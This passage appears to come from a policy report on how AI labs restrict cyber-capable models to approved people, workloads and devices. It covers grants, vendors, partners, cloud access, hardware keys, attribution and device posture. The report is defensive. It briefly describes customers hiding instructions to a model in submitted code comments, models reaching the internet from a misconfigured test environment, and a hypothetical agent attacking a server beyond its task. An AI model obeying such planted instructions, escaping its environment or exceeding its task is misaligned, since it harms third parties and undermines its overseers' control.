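The harm from a mistaken approval could also be harder to repair in biology. Developers can often patch a software flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. This is a good reason to admit fewer people when the evidence is doubtful, and it strengthens the case for limiting the data used to train the models. Axios reported that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI. A model trained without that data might be less useful to legitimate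 researchers, but it would also be less useful to anyone the lab had admitted by mistake.

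## Separating restricted access from ordinary accounts and partner systems

After a lab approves a company to use a restricted model, the lab's servers still need a way to identify which of the company's requests to allow. A large customer may have hundreds of employees who use the lab's ordinary models, a public chatbot, some contractors and a red team of eight, all under one company name. The lab has to give the red team access to the restricted model without giving it to the company's other users and systems.

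Permission to use the restricted model should be a separate grant, off by default and turned on only for particular people or software. The server should check for this permission on every request. Nobody should get it just because they work for the lab or an approved customer, or because they once tested a preview.

Unlike restricted models, general models on Anthropic's Enterprise plan are available by default. According to *Manage model access for your organization*, every model starts out enabled for everyone, and administrators switch off the ones they don't want people to use. An employee with several custom roles can use any model that at least one of those roles allows. These defaults are fine when the main worry is cost, because an oversight only wastes money. A restricted model with the same defaults would be open to every employee the administrator forgot to exclude. On the same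 plan, Anthropic therefore attaches its cyber grant only to custom roles, not built-in ones, so even the account owner doesn't get it automatically.

A provider that makes this check can publish details that the outsiders in April reportedly had to guess. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the model's identifier and the web address for requests. On Anthropic's developer platform, a request with the right model name can still fail with a 404 error, the standard web response for something that doesn't exist. When this happens, Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* recommends checking that the name is correct and that the request came from the right workspace. An outsider who guesses the name correctly may therefore get the same error as one who guesses wrongly.

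### How Anthropic assigns a grant

According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, every request on the company's developer platform runs in exactly one workspace, so a grant attached to one workspace has no effect in the others. Most workspaces have their own member list, but access to the default workspace depends on each person's organization-wide role. A grant attached there could reach every developer in the company, including people who joined later, without anyone deciding that they needed it. The ban on using the default workspace for the program prevents this.

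Administrators are harder to keep out because they automatically get full control of every workspace, and a company can't remove them from one without first taking away their administrator role. This may be why they count toward the seat caps. The best way to limit this access is to have fewer administrators.

Some API keys also work in more than one workspace. Software that uses such a key names the workspace in each request, and the server checks that the key's owner has access to it. But if a developer belongs to both the restricted security workspace and the company chatbot's workspace, one wrong setting could send the chatbot's traffic through the restricted one. A key that works in only one workspace prevents this mistake.

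Anthropic also advises customers with several tiers to keep each grant in its own workspace, role or cloud account. Otherwise, a malware analyst who joins a shared workspace to do defensive work might also get the red team's permissions.

Team plans have no such separation, because approval covers every user. If a company of 30 has three people doing security work, the other 27 get looser cyber safeguards too, and an attacker who stole the accountant's login would get the same access as one who stole a login from the security team. Anthropic limits the risk by offering these plans only its lowest tier, Defense Access, and by requiring separate permission before customers use an approved Team organization to serve their own clients. Team plans are still an exception to the rule that access should follow need.

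A company can keep approval from spreading to its Team plan by applying from a developer platform account, which Anthropic treats as a separate organization with its own application. However, its three security people would then have to work through the developer platform instead of the app their colleagues use.

### How OpenAI turns Daybreak on

In June 2026, OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organization or workspace for internal security work. OpenAI can now isolate Daybreak in a single project. A separate organization is a stronger barrier because a mistake in one project's settings can't remove it, but it also adds another set of users and credentials to manage. Project controls are probably the better choice for most companies, as long as somebody checks them.

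OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in default projects, where a company's unsorted work is likely to end up. Only an owner of the whole API organization can enable it for other projects. A project owner can't, so the head of a product team can't decide alone to give the team's software fewer safeguards. The software must also use a key from the enabled project. An old key copied from the chatbot won't give access to Daybreak, even if the same company pays for both.

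OpenAI sets up API access separately from access through ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. If a company enables Daybreak for an automated code scanner, its employees don't automatically get it in ChatGPT. For employees, OpenAI tells the workspace owner to switch Daybreak off in the settings that apply to everyone, then on for a particular role.

Software requests Daybreak through OpenAI's Responses API by setting the `access_programs.cyber` field to `daybreak_blue`, `daybreak_red` or `standard`. For one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI states that omitting the field means standard safeguards. Setting access for each request is useful when one project does several jobs. A program could request reduced refusals to analyse malware and leave them off when summarizing the results for managers.

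The field is much better at preventing accidents than at stopping someone who has stolen the project's key, since the thief can add the field too. It also can't extend an approval, so asking for Daybreak Red doesn't switch the request to GPT-6 Cyber.

Some older arrangements are still exceptions to the default-off rule. OpenAI warns that some organization-wide access may continue while customers move to project controls. In Codex, the Daybreak switch is off by default, but OpenAI says earlier models keep their existing behaviour in places that have no switch. During the move, an administrator can't conclude from a project's "off" setting that the whole organization is back to standard safeguards, and a test request would be better evidence.

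### Contractors, evaluators and other vendors

These rules mainly cover customers. The April incident involved a contractor at a firm that evaluated models for Anthropic, and the labs have published much less about how they separate such vendors.

Anthropic says a customer that relies on outside testers should have the testing firm apply to the program. If a bank instead added the firm's staff to its own workspace, Anthropic would have vetted the bank but not the testers using the model. OpenAI likewise limits Daybreak to the customer's own authorized team. A freelancer who spends six months on a bank's red team is a less clear case, so the bank would be wise to ask the lab before adding them.

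The table separates documented practice from recommendations for vendors who work for a lab or its customers.

| Measure | Documented practice | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environment | Outside testing firms apply to Anthropic's program themselves | Give each vendor its own workspace or project, closed to other vendors |
| Named models only | OpenAI confirms which models a customer may use, and approves GPT-6 Cyber separately | Let an evaluator use only the models in the current assignment |
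| End date | Anthropic advises customers to review workspace members periodically | End access automatically when the contract or evaluation ends |
| No reuse of preview permissions | Approval for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5-Cyber doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber | Make a new decision for each restricted model instead of copying the last list |

Outside experts support some of the recommendations. After the April incident, Summer Fowler, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, called for "tight vendor segmentation" and for treating outside AI testing environments like privileged access to a company's live systems. Her colleague Jeff Brown wanted the same rigour in reviewing access and removing it when contractors leave. The April incident is the best argument for limiting an evaluator to named models.

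Specifying which models an access grant covers matters more for evaluators than for most customers. Anthropic's customer tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models "starting with" certain versions, which suggests that later releases will be included too. This suits a security team that wants the newest model. But evaluators may work on models before anyone else has them, and a similarly open-ended grant would give every past evaluator access to each new model on its first day.

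Removing a person when their access ends doesn't always disable their credentials. On Anthropic's platform, a personal key stops working in a workspace soon after its owner leaves that workspace, but Anthropic says an older type of key, which belongs to the workspace, keeps working. A departing contractor who had copied one could still use it. The cyber program's limits on keys reduce this risk, but a lab that gives an evaluator access outside the program would also need to disable those workspace keys.

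A vendor testing a restricted model also needs a network that the model can't leave unless the test calls for it. In July, Anthropic reported incidents in which models reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment. Better permissions for people wouldn't have prevented those incidents.

Permissions from old previews are easy to reuse by mistake because the labels look similar. In June, Microsoft's *Claude models* listed Claude Fable 5 as a "preview" and Claude Mythos 5 as a "gated research preview". If a cloud company had kept one list of customers allowed to try previews, applying it to Mythos would have been a serious mistake, though harmless for Fable, which was already open to the public. Microsoft avoided this by leaving decisions about Mythos to Anthropic.

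The contracts differ too. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide beta and preview services "as is" and cap Anthropic's liability at $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less. A separate clause on trusted-access programs requires customers to accept any additional program terms before they get access, and lets Anthropic suspend those customers. A customer who has agreed to test a preview may therefore have to accept further terms to use a restricted model.

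### Partners who serve customers

A security company may want to use a restricted model on behalf of hundreds of clients that the lab has never vetted. By default, Anthropic allows only internal use (work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure) and independent bug bounty research. To use the model for clients, an organization needs additional approval for each service or product.

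| Arrangement | Who directs the model | What customers receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The security company's staff | Finished work that staff have reviewed | Anthropic accepts applications |
| Constrained product | The product, within limits set by its maker | Results, without the model's raw output | Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access |
| Unconstrained product | Potentially the customer, for example by typing prompts | Possibly the model's own answers | Not yet available |

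A penetration tester who uses Mythos to examine a client's network and then writes a report provides a managed service. A scanner that takes in code and returns a list of flaws could be a constrained product. Adding a text box where customers can ask the model about those flaws would probably make the product unconstrained, because customers could also use the box to make other requests.

A constrained product, like Claude Security, gives customers much less room to steer the model than direct access would, but still a little. For example, a customer of a code scanner could hide instructions to the model in the comments of the code they submit. The scanner's maker can reduce the risk by restricting what the product returns, but Anthropic's approval can't guarantee that the design will stop every customer who tries. This may be one reason Anthropic offers constrained products only its lowest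 tier.

OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from reselling access, building it into products for outsiders, or passing other people's requests through their own account (proxying). Approved partners have a separate route. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two arrangements for them, much like the ones Anthropic accepts. Partners can build approved capabilities into products with bounded workflows, or have trained staff operate the models and deliver the outcome. SentinelOne, for example, uses the models to help its experts analyse malware and evidence of break-ins. According to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*, when the partner program began, customers could benefit from the models, but direct access stayed with the partners.

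Sharing what a model found is different from sharing access to it. Babu (2026) reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* that Anthropic changed an earlier position in May and let Mythos users tell others about threats that might also affect them. This seems right because if a bank finds a flaw in software that hospitals also use, the hospitals need to know about it, and they can fix it without using the model to search for more. An attacker could still use a finding that includes a working exploit, so the bank should be careful about who receives that part.

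### Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many companies use AI models through a cloud provider instead of directly through the lab. A lab's approval can carry over to the cloud platform, but being a customer of the cloud provider isn't enough to get access to a restricted model.

For most cloud routes, Anthropic asks the customer to link a particular AWS account, Google Cloud project or Microsoft Azure subscription to its application. The customer runs a setup step in the cloud account to prove that it has administrative control. After approval, Anthropic turns on the tier for the linked account, so one department's approval doesn't open the model in every cloud account the company owns. Access to Mythos itself takes about five more business days.

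A company can link more accounts later without applying again. For Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Agent Platform, Anthropic says the company must also turn on the tier for each new account. Anthropic doesn't mention this step for the other cloud routes, so a newly linked account there may start with access already on. A careful administrator would check this before linking an account that holds customer-facing software.

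OpenAI began offering its program through Amazon in August (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Customers must enrol with OpenAI before requesting access to GPT-5.6 Cyber on AWS. Anthropic's program is currently available through Amazon Bedrock only to organizations with an exemption from the usual data retention, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the program normally requires.

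Google adds a consent step for what it calls Advanced AI. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, someone with authority to bind the customer must accept extra safety terms once for each project before enabling these models. The category includes every version of Mythos, but also Fable, which is generally available, so consent can't replace Anthropic's approval. Google lets administrators restrict who may give consent, and a company should use that control. Otherwise, a project administrator could accept monitoring terms for the whole company without asking its lawyers.

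Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* applies to one named project at a time. It also requires resellers to place equivalent duties on their customers and give Google the right to enforce those duties. These terms don't establish whether a reseller's customer should have access to a restricted model.

On the version of Anthropic's platform that runs through Amazon, a company can narrow access further within its cloud account by writing AWS permission rules for individual workspaces. For example, it can allow its developers into the default workspace, which exists from sign-up, and deny them the workspace that has been granted access to the restricted model.

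### A security firm with two kinds of work

Suppose a security firm has 40 employees, six of whom test the firm's own systems. The firm also sells a scanner that reads customers' code and returns a list of flaws. The firm uses Anthropic's developer platform, has approval for internal use, and has two administrators who aren't among the six testers.

The firm should create a workspace for the six people and attach the grant to it. The scanner should run in another workspace, with its own credentials and no grant. The two administrators can enter both workspaces, so the firm should count eight people as having restricted access. With OpenAI, the firm would similarly enable Daybreak in an internal project and keep the scanner in a different project with Daybreak off.

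If the firm later wants to use Mythos in the scanner, it should register the scanner with Anthropic as a constrained product and wait for approval. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and asks for a security contact and the company officer who signs off. After approval, it would still be sensible to keep the scanner and the six testers in separate workspaces, so that a leaked scanner credential doesn't expose the testers' access. If the six also start testing clients' networks, the firm needs another approval for a managed service.

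The most obvious mistake is to run the scanner in the testers' workspace. An engineer might do this to save time, by reusing a credential that already works. Every customer's code would then go to a model with looser safeguards, although Anthropic had approved only internal use. Anthropic could remove the firm from the program even if no customer did anything malicious. The error would at least be fairly easy to find, because the scanner's traffic would appear under the restricted workspace.

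A less obvious faulty setup keeps the two workspaces separate but connects them indirectly. The scanner sends difficult cases to an internal tool that the six built, the tool forwards them to Mythos, and the answers go back to the customers. The settings all look correct, and every request to Anthropic comes from an approved workspace with a valid credential. But the firm is now passing customers' requests through its internal access, which is the proxying that OpenAI also forbids. A permission check can't detect this because the requests come from the internal tool. Anthropic might notice that six testers seem to be examining code from hundreds of unrelated companies. The firm could prevent the problem by blocking connections from the scanner to the internal tool.

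## Tying each request to a named person or workload

Individual attribution means being able to show which person or named piece of software made a given request. If one of 75 testers starts using the model to attack a hospital, the lab needs to know which one. A permission check can confirm that a request came from an approved workspace without identifying who sent it.

A request can be attributed to a person only if the lab or employer has verified who that person is and nobody else can sign in to their account. Signing in starts a session, during which the server accepts requests from that browser or app without another sign-in. The server logs each request with its account and session, so an investigator can trace the request back to the person.

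When people share a login, the lab can't tell from the account which of them made a request. If five colleagues know one password, the log shows the same name for all five, even if the lab checked that person's passport. A team API key is usually worse, because anyone who finds it in a settings file can use it too. Better logging can't fix this, because the server never received the missing information. Sharing also puts honest users at risk, because if a colleague misuses the account, the person named on it can't easily prove it was someone else.

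### How a hardware key signs someone in

Passwords are weak evidence of who made a request because people can give them away, deliberately or by accident. In a phishing attack, a fake login page collects whatever the victim types and passes it to the real site. A six-digit code sent by text message doesn't help much, because the victim types that into the fake page too. Phishing-resistant authentication avoids this problem because nothing the victim could type would let the attacker log in.

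The usual tool is a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop or taps against a phone. It uses Web Authentication, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. When someone registers the device with a site, the device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the site. The site can use the public key to check signatures made with the private key, but not to produce them. According to W3C, each of these credentials belongs to a particular site and to the device that created it.

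Signing in then works like this:

1. The site sends the browser a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to, and asks the device for a signature.
3. The device looks for a private key that it created for that site, and the person touches it to approve the sign-in.
4. The device signs the challenge together with the address, and the browser sends the result to the site.
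5. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and address are its own. If everything matches, the session begins.

A criminal might copy OpenAI's login page at a different address and relay a genuine challenge from OpenAI. Even if the page fools the user, the browser uses the fake site's actual address, and the device has no private key for that address, so it can't sign the challenge. If the criminal did get a signature, OpenAI's server would reject it because it would cover the wrong address. An old signature from the genuine site would also fail, because each sign-in has a new challenge.

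W3C published WebAuthn Level 3, the latest version of the standard, in August 2026. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, it slightly loosens the rule that ties a passkey to a single site. The change helps companies that run several websites, but doesn't let an unrelated fake site join the group of related domains.

Credentials of this kind are also known as passkeys. Many people keep theirs on a phone or in a password manager instead of a separate device, and these passkeys also resist phishing. Some password managers copy passkeys between devices, which is convenient for one person with several devices. But if a team shares the password manager, it becomes harder to tell which member made a request. A lab that wants to rule out such sharing has to know what kind of device holds each passkey.

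In attestation, a device being registered sends the lab a signed statement about its model, which the lab can check using information from the manufacturer. The standard's abstract, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Web Authentication*, describes this as "cryptographic proof" of the device's properties. Without attestation, someone could write a program that imitates a hardware key, register it, and send copies to other people. Attestation establishes only the device's model, so the lab still has to work out who owns it.

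### What OpenAI requires of individuals

People who apply for OpenAI's Daybreak program as individuals must first have an eligible paid plan, at least one qualifying hardware key and Advanced Account Security turned on in their account. The key needs current FIDO2 certification, which covers devices that follow the industry's passkey standards. Its private key must be impossible to export, and OpenAI must be able to check the hardware key's model through attestation. Passkeys on a phone or in a password manager don't qualify, and neither do TrustKey's T110 and T120, although both are FIDO2 hardware keys.

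With the setting on, users can't sign in with a password or with codes sent by email or text message, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. They can't recover the account by email either. Otherwise, a thief who had taken over someone's email could reset the login without the hardware key. OpenAI also emails the owner about logins and shortens sessions. Recovery depends on single-use codes that the owner has to store safely, and an owner who loses both the codes and the keys can lose the account.

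Applicants can't begin the identity check until the account meets these requirements. Otherwise, someone else could take over the account after the check but before the applicant secured it, and register their own key. If a member later turns the setting off or removes their last qualifying key, OpenAI can withdraw Daybreak access. To get it back, the member has to fix the account, verify their identity again and go through another review.

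OpenAI tightened the rule in stages, which has caused some confusion about the deadline. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) said individual members using its most capable and permissive cyber models would need the setting from 1 June. A passkey stored in software was enough then. In July, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individuals would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September or would return to standard model access. The key manufacturer Yubico (2026) announced on 1 September that the requirement was live for "all" members of the program.

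OpenAI's current help page gives existing individual users until 1 October 2026 and says organizations follow a separate process. Perhaps new applicants needed a key from September and existing members got an extra month, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Its help page is the better source for its rules. All of these dates have now passed.

Members who register a hardware key may still be able to sign in without it. OpenAI lets them keep other passkeys for sign-in, and its help page doesn't say that a Daybreak session must begin with the hardware key. If a member can sign in with a passkey from a shared password manager, other people with access to that passkey could use the account too. OpenAI could prevent this by requiring the hardware key at the start of every session that uses reduced safeguards.

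Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* raises a different problem. Requiring a hardware key for every API request would prevent unattended use, because a person would have to touch the key each time. But if some requests don't need the key, a thief can steal the session instead. After sign-in, the browser holds a secret that identifies the session to the server, and malware that copies this secret may be able to send requests without the key.

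Most websites keep people signed in this way, so Forrester seems wrong to call this weakness unique to OpenAI, but its objection is right. Shorter sessions reduce the time a thief has, and asking for another touch before especially dangerous work would reduce it further.

Forrester suggests that software passkeys, synchronized securely and combined with continuous checks on the user, could be more convenient than hardware devices. That might be a good tradeoff for an ordinary business account, but for a restricted model it gives up some of the protection that comes from only one person being able to hold a device at a time.

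### How organizations sign in

Most employees of large companies can't use the individual route, because Advanced Account Security isn't available on accounts that an enterprise manages or whose email domain an enterprise has claimed. Their employer controls how they sign in, so the lab has to rely on the employer for much of the chain that ties a request to a named person.

In April, OpenAI let organizations attest that their single sign-on used phishing-resistant authentication, as an alternative to Advanced Account Security. OpenAI now tells customers to enable and enforce single sign-on in every organization or workspace where they use Daybreak Red. Without enforcement, an employee could keep using a personal password, and the account might still work after the employer had disabled the company login.

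Single sign-on isn't automatically phishing-resistant. If a company's login page accepts a password and a texted code, a fake copy of that page can collect both, and the thief can then sign in to OpenAI through the company's system as the employee. Companies therefore need both single sign-on and a phishing-resistant sign-in method, but the labs mostly rely on companies to report accurately which method they use.

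Enforced single sign-on may also miss people from outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Login and authentication FAQs and troubleshooting SSO, SCIM, and domain verification*, it applies only when the company has verified the domain of the user's email address, so a freelancer invited under a Gmail address could fall outside it. OpenAI's more recent *Troubleshooting SSO, workspace access, and domain verification* directs people on unverified domains to check a separate sign-on setting, so the result may now depend on how the company has set up its workspace. An administrator can check by inviting an outside test address before turning on Daybreak Red.

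Anthropic relies on a different mix of rules:

| Anthropic tier | Sign-in the organization must attest to | Company-domain accounts | Single sign-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Multi-factor, and phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant | Required | Not listed |
| Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant | Required | Required |

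Multi-factor authentication requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code, so a login can meet the requirement and still be vulnerable to phishing. The company-domain rule should keep the freelancer's Gmail account out of the upper two tiers. It seems odd that Anthropic doesn't list single sign-on for Red Team Access, because without it, a company that dismisses a tester has to remember to remove a separate Anthropic account.

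Single sign-on also doesn't control the use of API keys. In an OpenAI project with Daybreak enabled, approved users and services send requests with that project's key, and people can also use the key to sign in to Codex. If a company enforces single sign-on for its whole red team but someone pastes a key into the team's chat, the company loses much of the benefit. It would be better to have people use their own accounts and keep keys for software.

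### Giving software its own name

Software can't touch a security key to log in, and a program that runs every night shouldn't use an employee's login. It needs a service account, a named identity that isn't a person. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* explains that the company's service accounts have no email address, password or access to the developer website. The software proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential for that account. Anthropic distinguishes this from a workspace API key, a credential with no separate identity behind it.

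Suppose a security team runs three programs that use the model. One sorts malware samples, another checks that patches work, and the third scans the company's code. If all three share a service account and somebody uses it to ask for a way into a hospital's network, the log won't show which program the request came through. If each program has its own account, the log might show that it was the patch checker, and the company can shut that program down while the other two keep working. The company could also notice the problem sooner, because a question about a hospital's network stands out more among requests about patches than among the varied requests from a shared account.

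Every new Anthropic service account starts in the default workspace, which can't have a grant, so an administrator has to add it to the restricted workspace. That would be a good time to record which employee is responsible for the program, since the account itself doesn't have an owner with a login.

A company can undo this separation when it connects its own systems to the lab. OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference* describes rules that set which OpenAI account an outside program may act as. Each rule maps to exactly one account but can accept many outside identities. For example, a company could write one rule that accepts every program in its production system whose name begins with "codex-". If 40 programs match, all 40 appear to OpenAI as one account.

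Sharing one rule is reasonable for 40 copies of the same program, which companies often run to handle heavy demand, but it is a poor choice for 40 programs that do different things. OpenAI recommends separate rules for clearer attribution. It allows 50 active rules per identity provider and 50 active providers per organization, for a total of up to 2,500 rules, so few companies would run out and have to share them.

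OpenAI also lets a rule point to an ordinary user's account, but this can create two problems that a service account avoids. An engineer called Ana might run a nightly scan under her own account because it already has the right permissions. The scan's requests would then appear under Ana's name while she was asleep. If she moved to another team and lost her access, the scan could stop working, which would tempt someone to leave her access in place.

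AI agents make it harder to choose between tying a request to a person and tying it to a workload, because they behave partly like software and partly like someone acting for a user. If Ana asks an agent to check whether a flaw is real and it goes on to attack a neighbouring server, a log with only her name makes it look as if she ordered the attack. If the log names only the agent's service account, it doesn't show who started the task. Investigators need both names, so the company should give the agent a separate account and keep its own record of who started each task and what instructions they gave.

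### An alert at 02:14

Suppose a penetration testing firm has 75 people with access to a restricted model, and the lab gets an alert that someone in the firm's workspace is asking for help breaking into a hospital that isn't a client. The credential sent with the request determines what the lab can learn.

| Credential | What the log can prove | What remains unknown | What the lab can shut off |
|---|---|---|---|
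| Shared key | Someone used the team's key | Which of the 75 people it was, or whether an outsider had a copy | The key, along with everyone's work that relies on it |
| Service account for each workload | One particular program's account sent the request | Who wrote or changed the program's instructions | That program |
| Personal sign-in | The request came from a session on one person's account | Whether that person was at the keyboard | That person's account |

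With the shared key, the firm has to work out what happened that night from other evidence, such as its network records and who was working. It might find the person, but it might also question 75 people about a key that somebody posted online months ago. Replacing the key every seven days, as Anthropic currently requires for Defense Access, would rule out the old copy, but the firm still wouldn't know which colleague was using the new one.

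If the request came from the patch checker's own account, the firm has much less to search. An employee may have changed the program on Friday evening, or code it was checking may have contained hidden instructions, so the firm can look at the program's recent changes and the files it had been reading.

If the log shows Ana's account, the lab can suspend her access without affecting the other 74 people, but the log doesn't prove that she typed the request. Suppose she signed in by touching her hardware key at 09:05 on Saturday and her session was still open when the request came about 17 hours later. The touch is good evidence of where the key was at sign-in, but malware could have copied the session since then, or an agent she started earlier could still have been running. The lab should suspend her access first and ask her afterwards, since a mistaken suspension would disrupt some of her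 work, while a delay could do the hospital much more harm.

Anthropic requires API keys to be turned off in Red Team Access, so a testing firm on its developer platform shouldn't be able to share a key among several people or programs. OpenAI still lets Daybreak Red organizations use project keys, and each firm decides how many people and programs hold each one.

### Lent access and missing names

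A hardware key does little to stop a member who wants to share access, as the contractor in the April incident reportedly did. Ana can sign in and hand her laptop to a friend, or type the friend's questions herself. OpenAI forbids this, but it can't see who else is using her access.

Tying requests to a named person makes it riskier for that person to lend their access. A password can spread to many people without its owner noticing, but someone who gives away a hardware key can no longer use it. If the borrower causes serious harm, the lab will question the lender first. This should deter someone who values their job, though probably not someone who plans to disappear.

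Whether a lab can name the person making a request also depends on the customer. The lab has checked the identity of someone who joined as an individual, but it relies on a company's administrators to know who uses each company account.

An account called redteam-07 on the company's own domain could satisfy the domain rule even if Anthropic doesn't know who uses it. The company may hold the only record that connects the account to an employee, and in a small firm the person suspected of misuse may be the one who keeps that record. Anthropic could require a list of named users before it turns on Red Team Access, and ask for an update whenever the users change. Without that list, it can suspend redteam-07 in seconds but has to rely on the company to make sure the same person doesn't return as redteam-08.

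## Checking devices and networks

Even when Ana signs in with her own hardware key, her laptop may be infected. Malware could send requests through her session or read the model's answers. If the model has written a working exploit for a bank's software and Ana has saved it on her laptop, a thief can copy the file without sending the lab a request, so the lab's logs would show only Ana's approved testing.

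A borrowed laptop is risky even if it is free of malware. Suppose Ana's laptop breaks at a conference and she signs in on a friend's. The sign-in is genuine, but the friend may later find her session still open, along with any files she saved. Her employer can't erase those files because it doesn't control the laptop.

Device posture is the security state of the machine making a request. It includes who owns the machine, because a company can set rules for its own laptops that it couldn't easily impose on an employee's personal one. Central management software applies those rules to every company laptop and reports any that break them. It can check that malware protection is running and that the latest security updates are installed. It can also check for disk encryption, which stops a thief from reading the files on a laptop that is switched off but doesn't protect against malware while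 the laptop is in use.

These reports help only if they describe the laptop that is connecting. Google dealt with this in BeyondCorp, a project that let its employees work from any network. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) explain that each managed laptop gets a certificate, a signed digital document that identifies that machine. Google issues it only if the laptop is listed correctly in the company's inventory. Google uses the certificate to look up what it knows about the laptop, but the certificate doesn't grant access by itself.

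The laptop also has to prove that it holds a matching private key. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) says that nobody can clone this identity if the key is in secure hardware, such as the security chip in many computers. But malware on Ana's laptop can send requests from it, and the certificate would still correctly identify the laptop, so the company also needs to know what state the machine is in.

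### Deciding at each request

Many companies used to trust any machine on the office network, so an attacker who got in could easily reach everything else. In a zero-trust design, the company checks the user and the machine before giving access, even on the office network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a widely used description published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates the policy engine, which decides whether to allow access, from the enforcement point, which opens or closes the connection.

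Ward and Beyer describe what happens when a Google engineer opens an internal tool for reviewing code:

1. The laptop presents its certificate to a proxy, a server that stands between users and the tool.
2. If the proxy doesn't recognize the engineer, it sends them to single sign-on, where they log in and get a temporary token.
3. The access system looks up the engineer's job group, the laptop's record, and how far Google currently trusts each of them.
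4. It compares these signals with the tool's policy, which might admit only engineers on managed laptops with the highest trust level.
5. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request. Otherwise, it refuses.

Google repeats the check on every request. If Ana signs in at 09:00 and her malware protection reports an infection at 10:00, she can lose access straight away, even though her session is still valid. The check relies on that report, so it misses malware that the software doesn't recognize.

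The system can also limit access instead of refusing it. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from Google. A laptop that lacks some minor updates may lose access to the more sensitive applications. One that lacks a critical update or reports an infection may be limited to the services that can repair it. A laptop reported stolen gets no access.

A lab could do something similar with a restricted model. For example, Anthropic could apply Fable's safeguards to Mythos requests from a laptop that is a week behind on updates, then lift them once the owner installs the updates. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to do this yet.

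Rose and colleagues describe two ways to combine the signals. A company can require every condition, or it can add up a score and allow access above a threshold. A score seems like a bad choice for restricted models, because good results on some checks can outweigh a serious problem on another. Suppose a company gives 40 points for signing in with a hardware key, 30 for using the office network and 30 for a clean malware report, and requires more than 60. Ana's infected laptop would pass with 70, even though an infection should block access regardless of the other signals.

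These checks all depend on accurate records. Google drew on more than 15 sources of data about its devices, and Osborn and colleagues found that mistyped or missing details could lock employees out. Moving parts between laptops during repairs could also leave one record describing two machines. Google compares its records of a device with what it observes, which helps to catch such errors (Google, 2019). A firm with 40 employees can use a much simpler system, but it still needs an accurate list of its laptops.

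### What the labs require and what they can check

Google could build this system because it controlled both the laptops and the applications, whereas an AI lab controls only its own servers. Rose and colleagues point out that an organization can't impose its internal policies on ordinary customers, but may be able to apply some of them to outsiders with whom it has a special relationship. A trusted-access program is that kind of relationship, so a lab can set conditions for a customer's laptops, though it is much harder for the lab to know whether the customer meets them.

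A requirement is strongest when the lab enforces it technically, by having its servers block anyone who breaks it. A lab can also check evidence, such as an auditor's report, before it grants access. The weakest option is attestation, in which the lab takes the customer's word that it meets the requirement.

| Requirement | Where it applies | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Organization-controlled devices | Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized Access | Attested |
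| Outbound network controls | Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized Access | Attested |
| Managed devices with malware protection | Anthropic's Specialized Access | Attested |
| Approved outbound IP addresses | API access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, by default | Enforced |
| Completed security setup | OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | Evidence checked, though OpenAI doesn't say how |
| API keys turned off | Anthropic's Red Team and Specialized Access on its developer platform | Enforced |

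Under its published rule, Anthropic requires customers only to attest that they meet each device requirement, though its reviewers may ask for proof. Defense Access has no listed device requirement. By contrast, a workspace on the developer platform stays inactive until it meets the program's technical requirements, such as having API keys turned off.

Attestation still has some value, because it makes an honest company check its laptops before it signs. But it does little to catch honest mistakes. If a company has 75 laptops and the management software on four of them stopped reporting in March, its security chief could sincerely attest that all 75 are managed.

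Anthropic doesn't explain how "organization-controlled" differs from "managed". The most natural reading is that Red Team Access rules out personal laptops, while Specialized Access also requires central management software. The malware requirement will annoy some testers, because malware protection tends to delete their attack tools. A company can set the software to ignore the folder that holds those tools, but real malware could then hide there. Exempting only particular tools and scanning everything else would be safer.

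Outbound network controls limit where a company's machines can send data. They could stop malware on Ana's laptop from sending a stolen exploit to an unknown server, or stop an AI agent from attacking a system outside the test. Anthropic doesn't specify how strict the controls must be, so two companies with very different rules could both attest that they meet the requirement.

Anthropic's *Enforce network level access control with tenant restrictions* describes an optional control on outbound traffic. The customer's proxy adds a list of approved organizations to each request to Claude, and Anthropic blocks accounts that belong to any other organization. This stops employees from sending confidential code to personal Claude accounts over the company network, but it doesn't stop them from using the company's account on a laptop at home, where traffic may not pass through the proxy.

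A lab could strengthen the device rules without inspecting every laptop itself. It could ask for a report from the customer's management software listing the red team's laptops and when each one last checked in, which would give the lab evidence of compliance beyond the customer's word. To enforce the rule, it could accept requests only from machines with a certificate that the customer had issued to its managed laptops. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* already recommends certificates for traffic in the other direction, so that developers can confirm that a request to their servers comes from ChatGPT.

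### Why an approved address isn't an approved device

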